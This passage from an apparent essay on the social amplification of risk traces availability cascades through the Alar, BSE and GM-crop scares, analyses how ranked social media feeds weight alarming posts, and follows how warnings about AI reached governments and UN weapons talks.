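Ann speaks first and reports danger. Ben has his own evidence of danger and reports the same. Carla's evidence points to safety, but it cancels only one of their two reports, so she should still put the chance of danger at 70 per cent. She therefore reports danger too, as she would have done whatever her evidence. Because her report adds no information, the fourth resident is in the same position as Carla, and so is everyone after him, up to the hundredth. All hundred now agree, based on only two people's evidence. A newcomer who treats just ten of their reports as independent will put the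 chance of danger at 99.98 per cent, when it should still be 84.

If the chemical is harmless, this town ends up in a false alarm about 16 per cent of the time. If a hundred residents had each written their private evidence on a slip of paper, the majority would almost never have been wrong. As Kuran and Sunstein point out, the consensus is also fragile. If two residents published their evidence that the chemical was safe, and not just their conclusions, the odds would return to even.

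Fear for one's reputation makes a false alarm easier to start. Suppose Ben's evidence points to safety but Ann has reported a danger. He now puts the chance of danger at 50 per cent, and if nothing else mattered he might as well follow his own evidence. But if people who play down a danger to children look callous, even a slight worry about this will lead him to agree with Ann. Everyone after him faces the same choice, so one mistaken report can be enough to start a lasting alarm. In this version, a harmless chemical causes one about 38 per cent of the time. The benefit is that the town's chance of wrongly dismissing a real danger falls from 16 per cent to 11 per cent.

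Officials feel this pressure too. After TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people, rumours spread of a bomb or a missile. Kuran and Sunstein see signs that officials did not believe it was a terrorist attack but thought saying so would seem callous. Within 45 days, a White House commission proposed new security measures estimated to cost taxpayers $400 million a year. Investigators concluded in 2000 that a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault.

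Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", people who try to start a cascade to advance a cause. They thought such campaigns often did good by drawing attention to neglected problems. For the harmful ones, they proposed remedies similar to Breyer's: more insulation for civil servants and a public database of scientific risk estimates.

Confirming that an alarm was a cascade is hard because it requires knowing what people privately believed while they were saying something else. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that they chose cases that fitted their theory well, so the cases can't show how often cascades lead to bad rules. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic (who had helped devise the social amplification framework) and colleagues object to Sunstein's later work on different grounds. They argue that people's cultural values shape which risks they fear, and that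 what Sunstein treats as error is often a disagreement about how to live. If these critics are right, insulated experts given such decisions would be settling arguments about values without admitting it.

### Alar on apples

The best-known case in Kuran and Sunstein's article is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their colour. It breaks down into UDMH, which causes tumours in laboratory animals. By 1989 scientists had known of studies linking Alar to health problems for about 15 years, and the EPA had started the process of removing it from the market three times, according to Education Week (1989). One attempt, a formal review begun in July 1984, was still open.

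In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* told some 40 million viewers about a pesticide report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. An apple marked with a skull and crossbones appeared behind the presenter. The NRDC wanted so many outlets to carry its message that the story would "achieve a life of its own". The actress Meryl Streep joined the campaign, and schools took apples off their menus. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The price of a box of Red Delicious apples fell from $15.46 in February to $8.29 in June, according to ABC7 New York's *Chemicals coat apples decades after Alar scare* (2010).

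According to Kuran and Sunstein, the NRDC calculated that about one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer. The EPA's estimate at the time was one in 111,000, which it later lowered to one in 250,000. Per million children, the three estimates equal about 240, nine and four cases.

In May 1989 the EPA proposed to end all uses of Alar on food, but despite the alarm it refused to order an immediate suspension like the one it had imposed on the pesticide EDB in 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical* reported that the agency saw no significant short-term risk and expected a ban to take at least 18 months. The uproar did lead the agency to investigate how widely growers used Alar, and it raised its estimate to 15 per cent of the apple crop. In September it proposed to lower the legal limit on residues in stages,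 with none allowed after May 1991.

Through lost sales, the public forced Alar off the market before the law could. Uniroyal, the manufacturer, stopped selling it for food use on 2 June, according to the American Council on Science and Health (2009), a group that regards the episode as a baseless scare. EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) shows that the agency's November order approved a cancellation Uniroyal itself had requested.

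People still disagree about whether this was a false alarm. Elizabeth Whelan, then president of the American Council on Science and Health, wrote in 1996 that Alar on apples had never posed any risk to children or adults. Negin, in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, replied that the US National Toxicology Program and World Health Organization cancer experts regarded UDMH as a carcinogen, and that Uniroyal was among the council's funders. Some of the disagreement comes from treating Alar and UDMH, the chemical it turns into, as one substance. The United Nations panel that Kuran and Sunstein cite for the view that Alar is harmless was discussing Alar itself, while Negin's authorities were discussing UDMH.

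Negin also points out that federal courts threw out the apple growers' lawsuit against *60 Minutes*. The courts ruled that the growers could not prove the broadcast false, but did not find that it was true. Lynn Goldman, a paediatrician who reviewed the NRDC's report before publication, was probably about right. She agreed that Alar was breaking down into a carcinogen but refused to endorse the report, partly because she feared that people would mistake a long-term risk for an immediate one.

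The rule has lasted. EPA's *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993) still classed Alar and UDMH as probable human carcinogens, but it let growers keep using Alar on greenhouse flowers, where it estimated workers' added cancer risk at about one in a million. Downs's third stage, in which people discover the cost, did little to weaken the ban. Most apples were not treated with Alar, and in 1990 the head of an apple trade body told the *New York Times* that losing Alar was "not a major catastrophe for growers".

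The scare also led to laws that nobody in the NRDC's campaign wanted. By 1996 at least twelve states had passed laws that let food producers sue people who made unproven claims that their products were unsafe. But that same year Congress required pesticide limits to account for children's greater vulnerability, and one of the NRDC's campaigners gave the 1989 report some credit for the change.

### BSE in British beef

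The consensus that people had little to fear from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, was mistaken. British government scientists identified the disease in November 1986. Cattle were catching it from feed made partly from the remains of other cattle, and the government banned such feed in July 1988. In February 1989 an expert working party judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong.

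Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade can also spread reassurance and silence people worried about a serious danger.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. A week later the European Union banned Britain from exporting beef to any country. Britain kept cattle more than 30 months old out of the food supply and destroyed millions of them.

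The measure that probably did most to protect people came long before the public panic. In November 1989 the government banned cattle brain, spinal cord and other high-risk offal from human food. An official inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that ministers had not lied, but had misled people about the uncertainty because they were so anxious to prevent an overreaction. Those responsible for enforcing the offal ban were not told clearly enough that human lives might depend on it. Too little fear weakened the ban, and some slaughterhouses applied it carelessly.

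Variant CJD, the human form of BSE, has killed 178 people in Britain. In 2000, one group of modellers calculated that the total might be as high as 136,000. It would be unfair to use the low death toll to call the 1996 response excessive, since nobody knew at the time of that response how much infected meat it took to make a person ill or how long the disease took to appear.

The emergency rules lasted about ten years, despite costing billions of pounds. Testing replaced the 30-month rule in November 2005, and the EU lifted the last of the export ban in May 2006. The rules might have ended sooner, as Downs's cycle would suggest, if they had depended only on the British public, but other governments controlled the export ban and had their own voters to satisfy. The ban on feeding cattle remains to cattle is still in force, and the Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety in 2000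 from a ministry that also promoted farming, still operates.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) food reached European shops in 1996, the year of the BSE announcement. It did not cause alarm at first, and a clearly labelled GM tomato purée, cheaper than the ordinary kind, was popular in British supermarkets. That autumn, shipments of American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed, and environmental groups protested that shoppers had no choice. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found his experiments badly flawed, but by then newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein food" and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients.

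The EU approved no new GM crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004, although it never passed a law to stop approvals. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Denmark, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Approving a new crop required either the support of a large majority of governments or a European Commission willing to proceed without it, so opponents only had to withhold consent. They had little need for what Kingdon calls a policy window, a period when advocates have a chance to get a new policy adopted. The same amount of public alarm has more effect when a product needs approval than when it is legal until someone bans it.

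The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and approvals resumed the next month. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled that the halt had caused unlawful delays, without deciding whether GM food was safe. A 2015 law let each EU country ban the growing of GM crops on its own territory even if the EU had approved them, and 17 countries did so for their whole territory.

Later reviews found little support for fears about eating GM food. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects and concluded that genetic modification was no riskier in itself than conventional plant breeding, and the US National Academies reached a similar view of GM foods in 2016. There was stronger evidence for environmental objections. In large British field trials, published in 2003, GM beet and oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds and insects than conventional ones because of the weedkillers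 farmers used on them.

This looks like a good example of an availability cascade, but most Americans ate the same soya without complaint. *Precautions against What* (Sunstein, 2005) argues that easily remembered examples help explain why countries fear different things. Europeans had just learned from BSE that officials could call a food safe and be wrong. BSE cannot be the whole explanation, because Austria had found no cases in its own cattle when more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against GM products in April 1997.

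Voters didn't have to give up anything they valued, which may explain more about why the restrictions lasted. European shoppers saw almost no benefit from GM crops, which mainly helped seed companies and farmers, many of them American. The third stage of Downs's cycle, when the public realizes how much it would have to sacrifice to solve a problem, therefore hardly began.

### Catastrophes that nobody remembers

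Apples and beef are familiar, and even GM crops could remind people of an earlier food scandal. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) asks what happens when a danger has no precedent. The title adapts the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, ruin it because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn to prevent this because they see the stocks shrinking and have time to agree on limits. An "uncommons" risk is a rare catastrophe that gives societies no chance to learn in this way.

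Wiener gives several reasons why people neglect these risks. People can't remember a similar event that would make them easy to imagine. Concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, so a billion deaths may move people little more than a million, or even less than the death of one named child. Legal penalties lose their deterrent effect too, because a company can't pay damages for a disaster that destroys both the company and the courts. Wiener therefore expects experts to be more worried than the public, the reverse of what Breyer found for water pollution.

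Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is that society may be unable to learn from the first disaster, not just that the risk is uncertain. A partial meltdown in Pennsylvania led to better training at other reactors, but nobody could revise the rules after human extinction. This argument applies directly to catastrophic AI risk. Wiener does not conclude that every frightening possibility should be banned, because a precaution against one catastrophe may make another more likely.

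Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, warn of the opposite danger, that when an outcome is dreadful enough, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated the effect in 2001 by asking people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 per cent and only $10 when it was 99 per cent. For a possible loss of $20 in cash, the answers were $1 and $18. If people respond to extinction as they do to electric shocks, a vivid account of it could win support for very costly measures, however small the probability.

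These two views conflict less than they appear to. Sunstein and Zeckhauser say that availability can lead people to take excessive precautions when they can recall an event and to neglect the risk when they can't. The shock experiment shows how people react when they are presented with a danger and asked to put a price on avoiding it. Wiener's argument is about whether they would think of the danger without being prompted, or keep thinking about it when they had other things to pay for.

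Testing Wiener's view against Sunstein and Zeckhauser's would therefore require comparing what people say when prompted with what they raise unprompted, comparing public estimates of the probability with those of experts, and looking at spending before the first disaster. On spending, the search for smaller asteroids supports Wiener, since Congress provided no new money for it even after two popular films about impacts. Europe's halt on GM crop approvals is better evidence for Sunstein and Zeckhauser, because governments acted without any GM disaster to remember. But European voters gave up very little when the approvals stopped, so the halt is a poor measure of how much they feared the risk.

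## 2010 to 2026: what ranked feeds do to frightening content

In 1989 one television programme could show 40 million people the same apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Many warnings now reach people through a ranked feed, a stream of posts ordered by software that predicts what each user will watch, share or comment on. Two people who follow the same accounts can see different warnings, and no editor has picked either set. A frightening post's reach depends on how people react to it and how much weight the company running the feed gives each kind of reaction.

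### How a feed orders posts

In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with EdgeRank, a formula its engineers had written by hand. It combined a guess at how much a user wanted to hear from the person posting, a weight for the type of post (photos counted for more than text) and the post's age. Machine learning soon replaced it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, describes the method that most large platforms now share. Software first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. For each one it estimates the probability that this user will like it, share it or comment on it, mostly from what similar users did with similar posts. It then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest totals at the top:

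score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a share × weight of a share) + (chance of a comment × weight of a comment) + …

Engineers weight some interactions far more heavily than others. In 2018, Facebook counted a share as 30 likes. It cut that to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. On Twitter in 2023, a reply counted as 27 likes, according to an earlier analysis cited in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026).

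Suppose the software predicts that a calm explanation of chatbots, shown to 1,000 people, will get 30 likes, one share and two comments. It predicts that a warning that AI will kill everyone will get 20 likes, three shares and four comments. These responses are invented, but the share weights in the table are Facebook's from 2018 and 2020, and the comment weight of 27 is Twitter's. The first two rows exclude comments.

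| One share equals | One comment equals | Calm post's score | Alarming post's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 likes | not counted | 60 | 110 |
| 1.5 likes | not counted | 31.5 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 likes | 27 likes | 85.5 | 132.5 |

People behave the same way in all three rows. If comments are not counted, the alarming post ranks first whenever a share is worth more than five likes. The bottom row resembles what may have happened at Facebook in 2020, when comments kept a high weight after shares had lost theirs. The Knight First Amendment Institute suspects that this helped posts that start arguments.

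A ranking formula can also lower a post's score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a user clicking "not interested". If each such complaint cancelled 100 likes, one extra complaint from every 2,000 viewers would make the calm post rank first again in the bottom row.

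The ranking formula has no term for fear. Engineers put little psychology into it, and it mostly finds patterns in past behaviour. On most platforms users respond to fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, so a small minority's reactions have a large effect on the ranking. Companies can still change the outcome if they accept that people may use the app less. In early 2021 Facebook trained software to recognise posts that users in a survey had called "bad for the world". When it ranked those posts lower, people opened the app less often, so the company settled for a weaker version.

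Outsiders can check more of this than they once could. Twitter, which became X in 2023, has published much of its code, and X describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted responses. The 2025 version that Bekavac and Mayer examined predicted 15 kinds of response, but all the published weights were zero because X kept the real ones elsewhere. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report in the Russian trade press, says X added its working weights on 13 August 2026. Copying a post's link now counts 40 times as much as liking it. People usually copy a link to send it to somebody, so this weight favours posts they feel they must pass on.

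### Bad news, outrage and dread

The weights favor or penalize frightening posts only if people react to those posts differently than to others. Most of the research on those reactions is about negative wording or moral outrage, neither of which is quite the same as fear.

The best evidence on negative wording comes from Upworthy, a news site that used to show visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story to see which drew more clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which visitors had seen some 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, or about 35 extra clicks for every 100,000 times a headline appeared. Because the headlines were assigned at random, the words almost certainly caused the difference.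 Words expressing sadness also raised the click rate, but words expressing fear slightly lowered it.

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady and colleagues, 2017) examined outrage in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. It found that each word carrying both emotion and moral judgement was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. This was a correlation, and Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) did not find it consistently in other collections of tweets. They also showed that a meaningless measure, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet, could appear to predict its spread.

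A later study by Brady and colleagues (2021) may matter more for feeds, because it followed the people who write the posts. In 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, those who received more likes and retweets than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it afterwards. Ranking can strengthen this effect. If one video is 10 per cent more engaging than another, repeated recommendations may eventually give it a hundred times the audience, and a creator who makes a living from videos will notice which video did better.

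In 2018, Jagiello and Hills tested how dread affects the messages people pass on when no software ranks them. They arranged 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, in 14 chains. Half the chains dealt with nuclear energy and half with food additives, which the participants dreaded less. The first person in each chain read four articles covering both benefits and dangers, then wrote a message for the next person. Each later person read only the previous message and wrote a new one, for eight links in all.

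In the chains about nuclear energy, 74 per cent of the statements were negative, compared with 65 per cent in the chains about food additives. The nuclear messages grew clearly more negative as people passed them along, while the rise for food additives was too small to rule out chance. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity builds up faster for dreaded topics, but their direct comparison of the two trends found no significant difference. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that people pass on a gloomier picture of a danger they dread.

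At the sixth link of each chain, Jagiello and Hills gave two people the latest message and gave one of them the original articles as well. Those who saw the articles distorted 20 per cent of statements, compared with 61 per cent among those who did not, but their messages were not significantly less negative. A balanced explanation seems to correct the facts in an alarming story without changing its tone. People who already knew more about a topic changed their opinions less after reading a negative message.

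### What audits of X and TikTok have measured

Auditors usually measure what ranking adds to these human tendencies by comparing a ranked feed with a list of the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Milli and colleagues made this comparison with about 800 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Of the political tweets the ranking software picked, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the newest ones. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which surveys such audits, notes that users said they did not want the divisive tweets.

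*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the volunteers with 1,120 accounts run by a language model. Each account had a fixed character with an age, a home town and political views based on survey data. For 24 days from the US election of November 2024, the accounts read both of X's feeds several times a day and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. The ranked feed contained 39.2 per cent more toxic posts and 32.3 per cent more polarising posts than the plain one. These are relative differences, so if five posts in a hundred were toxic in the plain feed, about seven in a hundred would be toxic in the ranked feed. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so part of the gap may come from the wider choice of posts rather than their order.

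On X, posts that clashed with a user's stated values were also more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that matched them. Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about what mattered to them and then compared their feeds, according to *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The researchers think this happens because people respond to posts that annoy them, and the software treats the response as interest.

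None of these audits counted frightening posts. A scientist's calm explanation of why AI might end the human race would register as neither toxic nor polarising. The audits do show that X's ranking favoured hostility, which would help an AI warning that blames somebody more than one that only frightens people.

On TikTok, where people rely less on following accounts, the feed adjusts quickly to what each person watches. In *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) assigned interests to automated accounts and let them watch videos. The feed showed each account more videos matching its interests, with most of the increase in the first 200 videos, or about an hour of viewing at 20 seconds each. A person who lingers over videos about AI and extinction could plausibly get many more of them by the end of an evening, while most other users see hardly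 any. Large total view counts would then come mainly from a small, heavily exposed audience.

Changing people's feeds may not change their opinions, at least not quickly. Before the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues switched a random portion of about 45,000 Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in their political attitudes. However, opinions about parties are unusually hard to change, and opinions about a new danger that people know little about might change more easily.

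### Food scares on TikTok

*Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (October 2026) studied fear directly. Shin, Chaudhary and two colleagues collected TikTok videos about food with search terms such as "toxic food" and "healthy recipes", taking no more than two from any creator so that no single account could dominate. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google AI model, then watched 97,234 videos and sorted them using written rules. A video counted as Fear if it had at least two of ten features, or just one if its whole tone was alarming. The features included the word "poison", an order to stop eating something now, and a claim that officials were hiding the truth. Gemini classified 12,698 videos as Fear.

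| Typical (median) video | Fear | Other | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,033 | 2,741 | 0.38 | not given |
| Shares per 1,000 views | 1.42 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 1.7 or 2.1 |
| Days until half the comments had arrived | 1.82 | 1.03 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The adjusted ratios account for views, length, year and type of search term, and the two figures for sharing come from two statistical methods. The typical fear video got 62 per cent fewer views than other food videos, but its viewers shared it about twice as readily and the discussion lasted about 1.6 times as long.

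Extra sharing probably made up for much of the smaller audience of a typical fear video. Multiplying the raw medians gives about 1.5 shares for a typical fear video and 1.7 for a typical other video, or some 12 per cent fewer. This estimate is rough, because multiplying two medians does not give the median number of shares. The adjusted sharing ratios cannot be combined with the 62 per cent gap in views to improve it, because they compare videos with the same number of views. The total for all fear videos remains unknown, since a few hits can outweigh thousands of ordinary videos. Viewers shared one video about a food recall 36,891 times, as often as some 25,000 typical fear videos put together.

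The same medians show how much the weights matter. Fear videos got 29.0 likes per 1,000 views and other videos got 32.5. A feed that counted only likes and shares would rank the typical fear video higher than the typical other video if a share counted for more than about 4.3 likes. The fear video's score would be about 40 per cent higher with Facebook's 2018 weight for shares and about 7 per cent lower with its 2020 weight. TikTok also counts watch time, and outsiders do not know its current weights. The low view counts suggest that fear videos got no large boost, but their creators may have had fewer followers, which Shin and Chaudhary did not record.

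Comments on the fear videos expressed anger and disgust more often than fear. Software that detects emotions found anger in 21.9 per cent of comments on fear videos and 14.0 per cent of comments on others. The figures were 26.0 and 16.9 per cent for disgust, and 4.6 and 3.4 per cent for fear. In some of the most popular comments, people blamed regulators, and one told the US Food and Drug Administration "to do better". Fear videos also drew 84 per cent of the comments about an older scare, genetically modified or "bioengineered" ingredients, though they drew only 18 per cent of all comments.

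Some viewers disputed the alarm, while others added to it. Under fear videos, 13.9 per cent of replies to comments challenged or corrected a health claim, compared with 4.4 per cent under other videos, and 9.1 per cent made the alarm worse, compared with 1.0 per cent. Negative comments were no more likely to draw a negative reply under fear videos than under others, but positive comments drew a positive reply only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent.

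People confirmed 72 per cent of Gemini's Fear labels on videos where two human annotators had agreed. With the disputed videos included, that share fell to 64 per cent, so roughly a third of the fear group may not have belonged there. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are. When Shin and Chaudhary kept only Gemini's most confident labels, 94 per cent of which people confirmed, the raw sharing ratio rose to 3.0. Those labels probably also favour the most lurid videos, so 3.0 likely overstates the ratio for a typical fear video.

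A bigger doubt is whether fear caused the pattern at all. Shin and Chaudhary found 1,620 creators who had posted both kinds of video and compared each creator's fear video with their other one. The sharing ratio fell to 1.2, and the difference in how long discussion lasted was no longer statistically significant. The sample for discussion was small, so that effect may still exist. But some of fear's apparent effect may come from the kind of person who makes fear videos, or the kind of audience they attract.

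The study also cannot explain why the discussions lasted. Viewers may have kept returning to argue, or TikTok's software may have kept showing well-shared videos to new people. In one video, a clinician told parents to stop letting children eat Takis crisps, and half the comments arrived more than 234 days after upload. X's main ranking drops any post more than 48 hours old, so a warning there has less chance to build an audience slowly.

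*Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content*, by Tizzani and Mejova, found nearly the opposite timing in another health scare. It tracked 7,213 YouTube videos about vaccination from November 2024 to May 2025. Videos critical of vaccines drew about two and a half times as many likes and comments per view as strongly favourable ones. They also reached 90 per cent of their views in 18 days, compared with 32 for the favourable videos, although most of that lead disappeared once the researchers allowed for the critical videos' greater total engagement. Commenters under the critical videos mostly agreed with them, whereas TikTok's food-fear viewers argued. The vaccine study timed views and the TikTok study timed comments, and a video that questions vaccines need not be frightening. Both studies found more engagement per view for the videos that raised alarm or doubt, but there seems to be no fixed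 rule about whether alarming videos spread fast or slowly.

Applying the food results to AI requires even more caution. Someone frightened by a video about cereal can throw the cereal away and tell a friend to do the same, which may be why people share such videos, but a viewer frightened of AI has no comparable remedy to pass on. In Jagiello and Hills's experiment, food additives were less dreaded than nuclear energy, which catastrophic AI risk more closely resembles. That might make AI warnings spread more readily, though frightening words, if anything, put off Upworthy's readers.

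Shin and Chaudhary counted a video as Fear only if it created unnecessary fear, and put responsible recall notices in the other group. Their annotators could often use what is known about food to judge whether fear was unnecessary, but still disagreed on about one video in ten. Nobody could judge a video about human extinction that way, so a similar study of AI would probably have to record only how alarming each video was.

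### Adding feeds to the 1988 framework

Risk researchers began adapting the social amplification framework to social media before they could measure much of this. Fellenor and colleagues (2018), in *The social amplification of risk on Twitter*, analysed 25,600 tweets about ash dieback, a fungal disease of trees that drew heavy press coverage when it appeared in Britain in 2012. Many people linked to newspaper reports but picked out the part that suited their own interests or the groups they identified with. Fellenor and colleagues called this "piggybacking" and the selected pieces "frame fragments". Newspapers still supplied much of the material, but they no longer controlled which part of a story spread.

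Wirz and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Social Amplification of Risk*, studied public posts on Facebook and Twitter about the Zika virus in English, Spanish and Portuguese. How much people blamed different groups varied by language and platform. Posts about genetically engineered mosquitoes, a proposed way to control the disease, were more negative on Facebook than on Twitter. A single outbreak thus produced several public reactions, and a researcher who read only English tweets would have missed most of them. Research on AI fear that relies on English-language posts from one platform has the same weakness.

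Both studies concentrated on what people wrote. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026), which examines reactions to a change in X's privacy terms, turns to the ranking software and treats it as an amplification station in its own right. It argues that X made anxious posts more visible and filtered out calm, technical ones. Its evidence is a set of regressions showing that anxiety and visibility were correlated. But users could have spread the anxious posts without any help from the ranking, so the regressions don't establish the paper's claim that the software caused the panic.

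Treating a feed as a station still makes sense if the term covers changes to a message's distribution as well as its content. A journalist who shortens a scientist's warning changes its content, while ranking software changes who sees a video and how often, without altering its words or pictures. A feed therefore acts directly on volume, one of the four properties that Kasperson and colleagues thought important. Creators supply the drama and the symbols, and they adjust both when they see which videos did well.

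Feeds also make a signal harder to trace. A researcher could learn what the public had heard about the pesticide EDB in 1984 by reading the newspapers, but to learn what people have heard about AI, she needs records of what each of them saw, which the platforms hold. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, such as harm to public health or elections. Bekavac and Mayer think this access could extend to ranking code, although the law does not explicitly mention code.

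## 2014 to 2023: how fear of AI reached governments

Fear of AI started with things that well-known people said, whereas most research on the social amplification of risk starts from physical evidence of a danger, such as a damaged reactor or a pesticide in grain. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the social amplification framework to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They examined when a significant number of posts began to connect AI with risk, which risks people had in mind, and where the idea came from. Existential risk, which includes human extinction, became a popular topic after the last quarter of 2014 and came to dominate the image of AI risk. Neri and Cozman attribute this to experts who took public positions rather than to any disaster.

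The dates fit a run of warnings that year. In May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) complained in *Stephen Hawking*, a newspaper article tied to the science fiction film *Transcendence*, that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the dangers of AI. A University of Nottingham blog quotes their view that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". In August the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". According to the website Emerj, Musk's earlier remarks had drawn little attention. By December Musk had called AI probably our biggest existential threat, and the physicist Stephen Hawking had said it "could spell the end of the human race". The World Economic Forum's *What risks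 does artificial intelligence pose?* (2015) notes that Hawking said this while welcoming smarter predictive software for his own speech computer.

Automated systems had already caused real accidents. In May 2010, trading software helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, though prices soon recovered. In August 2012, a faulty program cost the broker Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident gave the public a lasting picture of what AI might do.

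The framework is awkward to apply when there is fear but no disaster. In the 1988 paper, a report can count as a risk event, but the reports it discusses concern something inspectors can measure. After Three Mile Island, a commission could examine the valve and the control room, say what had gone wrong and recommend better training. Nobody can hold an inquiry into an extinction that has not happened, so the argument continues without a finding that might calm people or tell officials what to fix. Prominent scientists were also trying to alarm a fairly optimistic public, a reversal of the usual roles. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared AI experts on Twitter with other users tweeting about AI, and found both groups optimistic but the experts more negative.

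That result also limits what Neri and Cozman's finding shows. Existential risk could dominate the posts that linked AI with risk while most people tweeting about AI were pleased with it. The timing makes it likely that the famous speakers started the change, but Neri and Cozman acknowledge that showing how the warnings spread would take a network analysis, which they left for later work.

Neri and Cozman count new institutes, new companies and a White House policy initiative among the secondary impacts that soon followed. Musk and the investor Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in December 2015, partly out of worry about who would build powerful AI and how. The White House published a report on AI in October 2016, but it attenuated the warning by judging that concerns about superintelligent machines should have little impact on current policy.

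### *Slaughterbots* at the United Nations

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, tried to supply the missing picture with *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film of just under eight minutes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had co-written the 2014 article with Hawking, made it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The film opens with a product launch, where a chief executive demonstrates a tiny drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them with a small explosive charge. Later, swarms of the drones enter a lecture hall and hunt down students who have shared a certain political video.

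In November 2017, Russell presented the film in Geneva at an event during a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons, according to *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017). He appears at the end of the film to warn that the technology already exists. Crowder (2017) found the film "deeply creepy" and noted that few films about arms control get hundreds of thousands of hits on YouTube. The German broadcaster DW reported that it had more than 2.5 million views by August 2018.

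Diplomats were less impressed. Digital Trends reported that Amandeep Gill, India's disarmament ambassador, told the meeting, "The robots are not taking over the world." The military analyst Paul Scharre argued that defences against small drones were feasible and that no government was known to be planning to mass-produce such weapons for use against civilians. Russell and his colleagues published a rebuttal.

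Polls suggest that public opinion changed modestly at most. In January 2017, ten months before the film, the polling company Ipsos found 56 per cent of adults across a range of countries opposed to autonomous weapons. In December 2018, it found 61 per cent opposed across 26 countries. Other campaigning continued between the polls, so the film can account for only some unknown part of the five-point difference.

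The consensus rule at the UN talks on autonomous weapons was a bigger obstacle than the public. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, supported further work on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, but the resolution was not binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Geneva conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules, and the UN secretary-general wanted them to begin that year. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the text leaves the accord's legal status unsettled.

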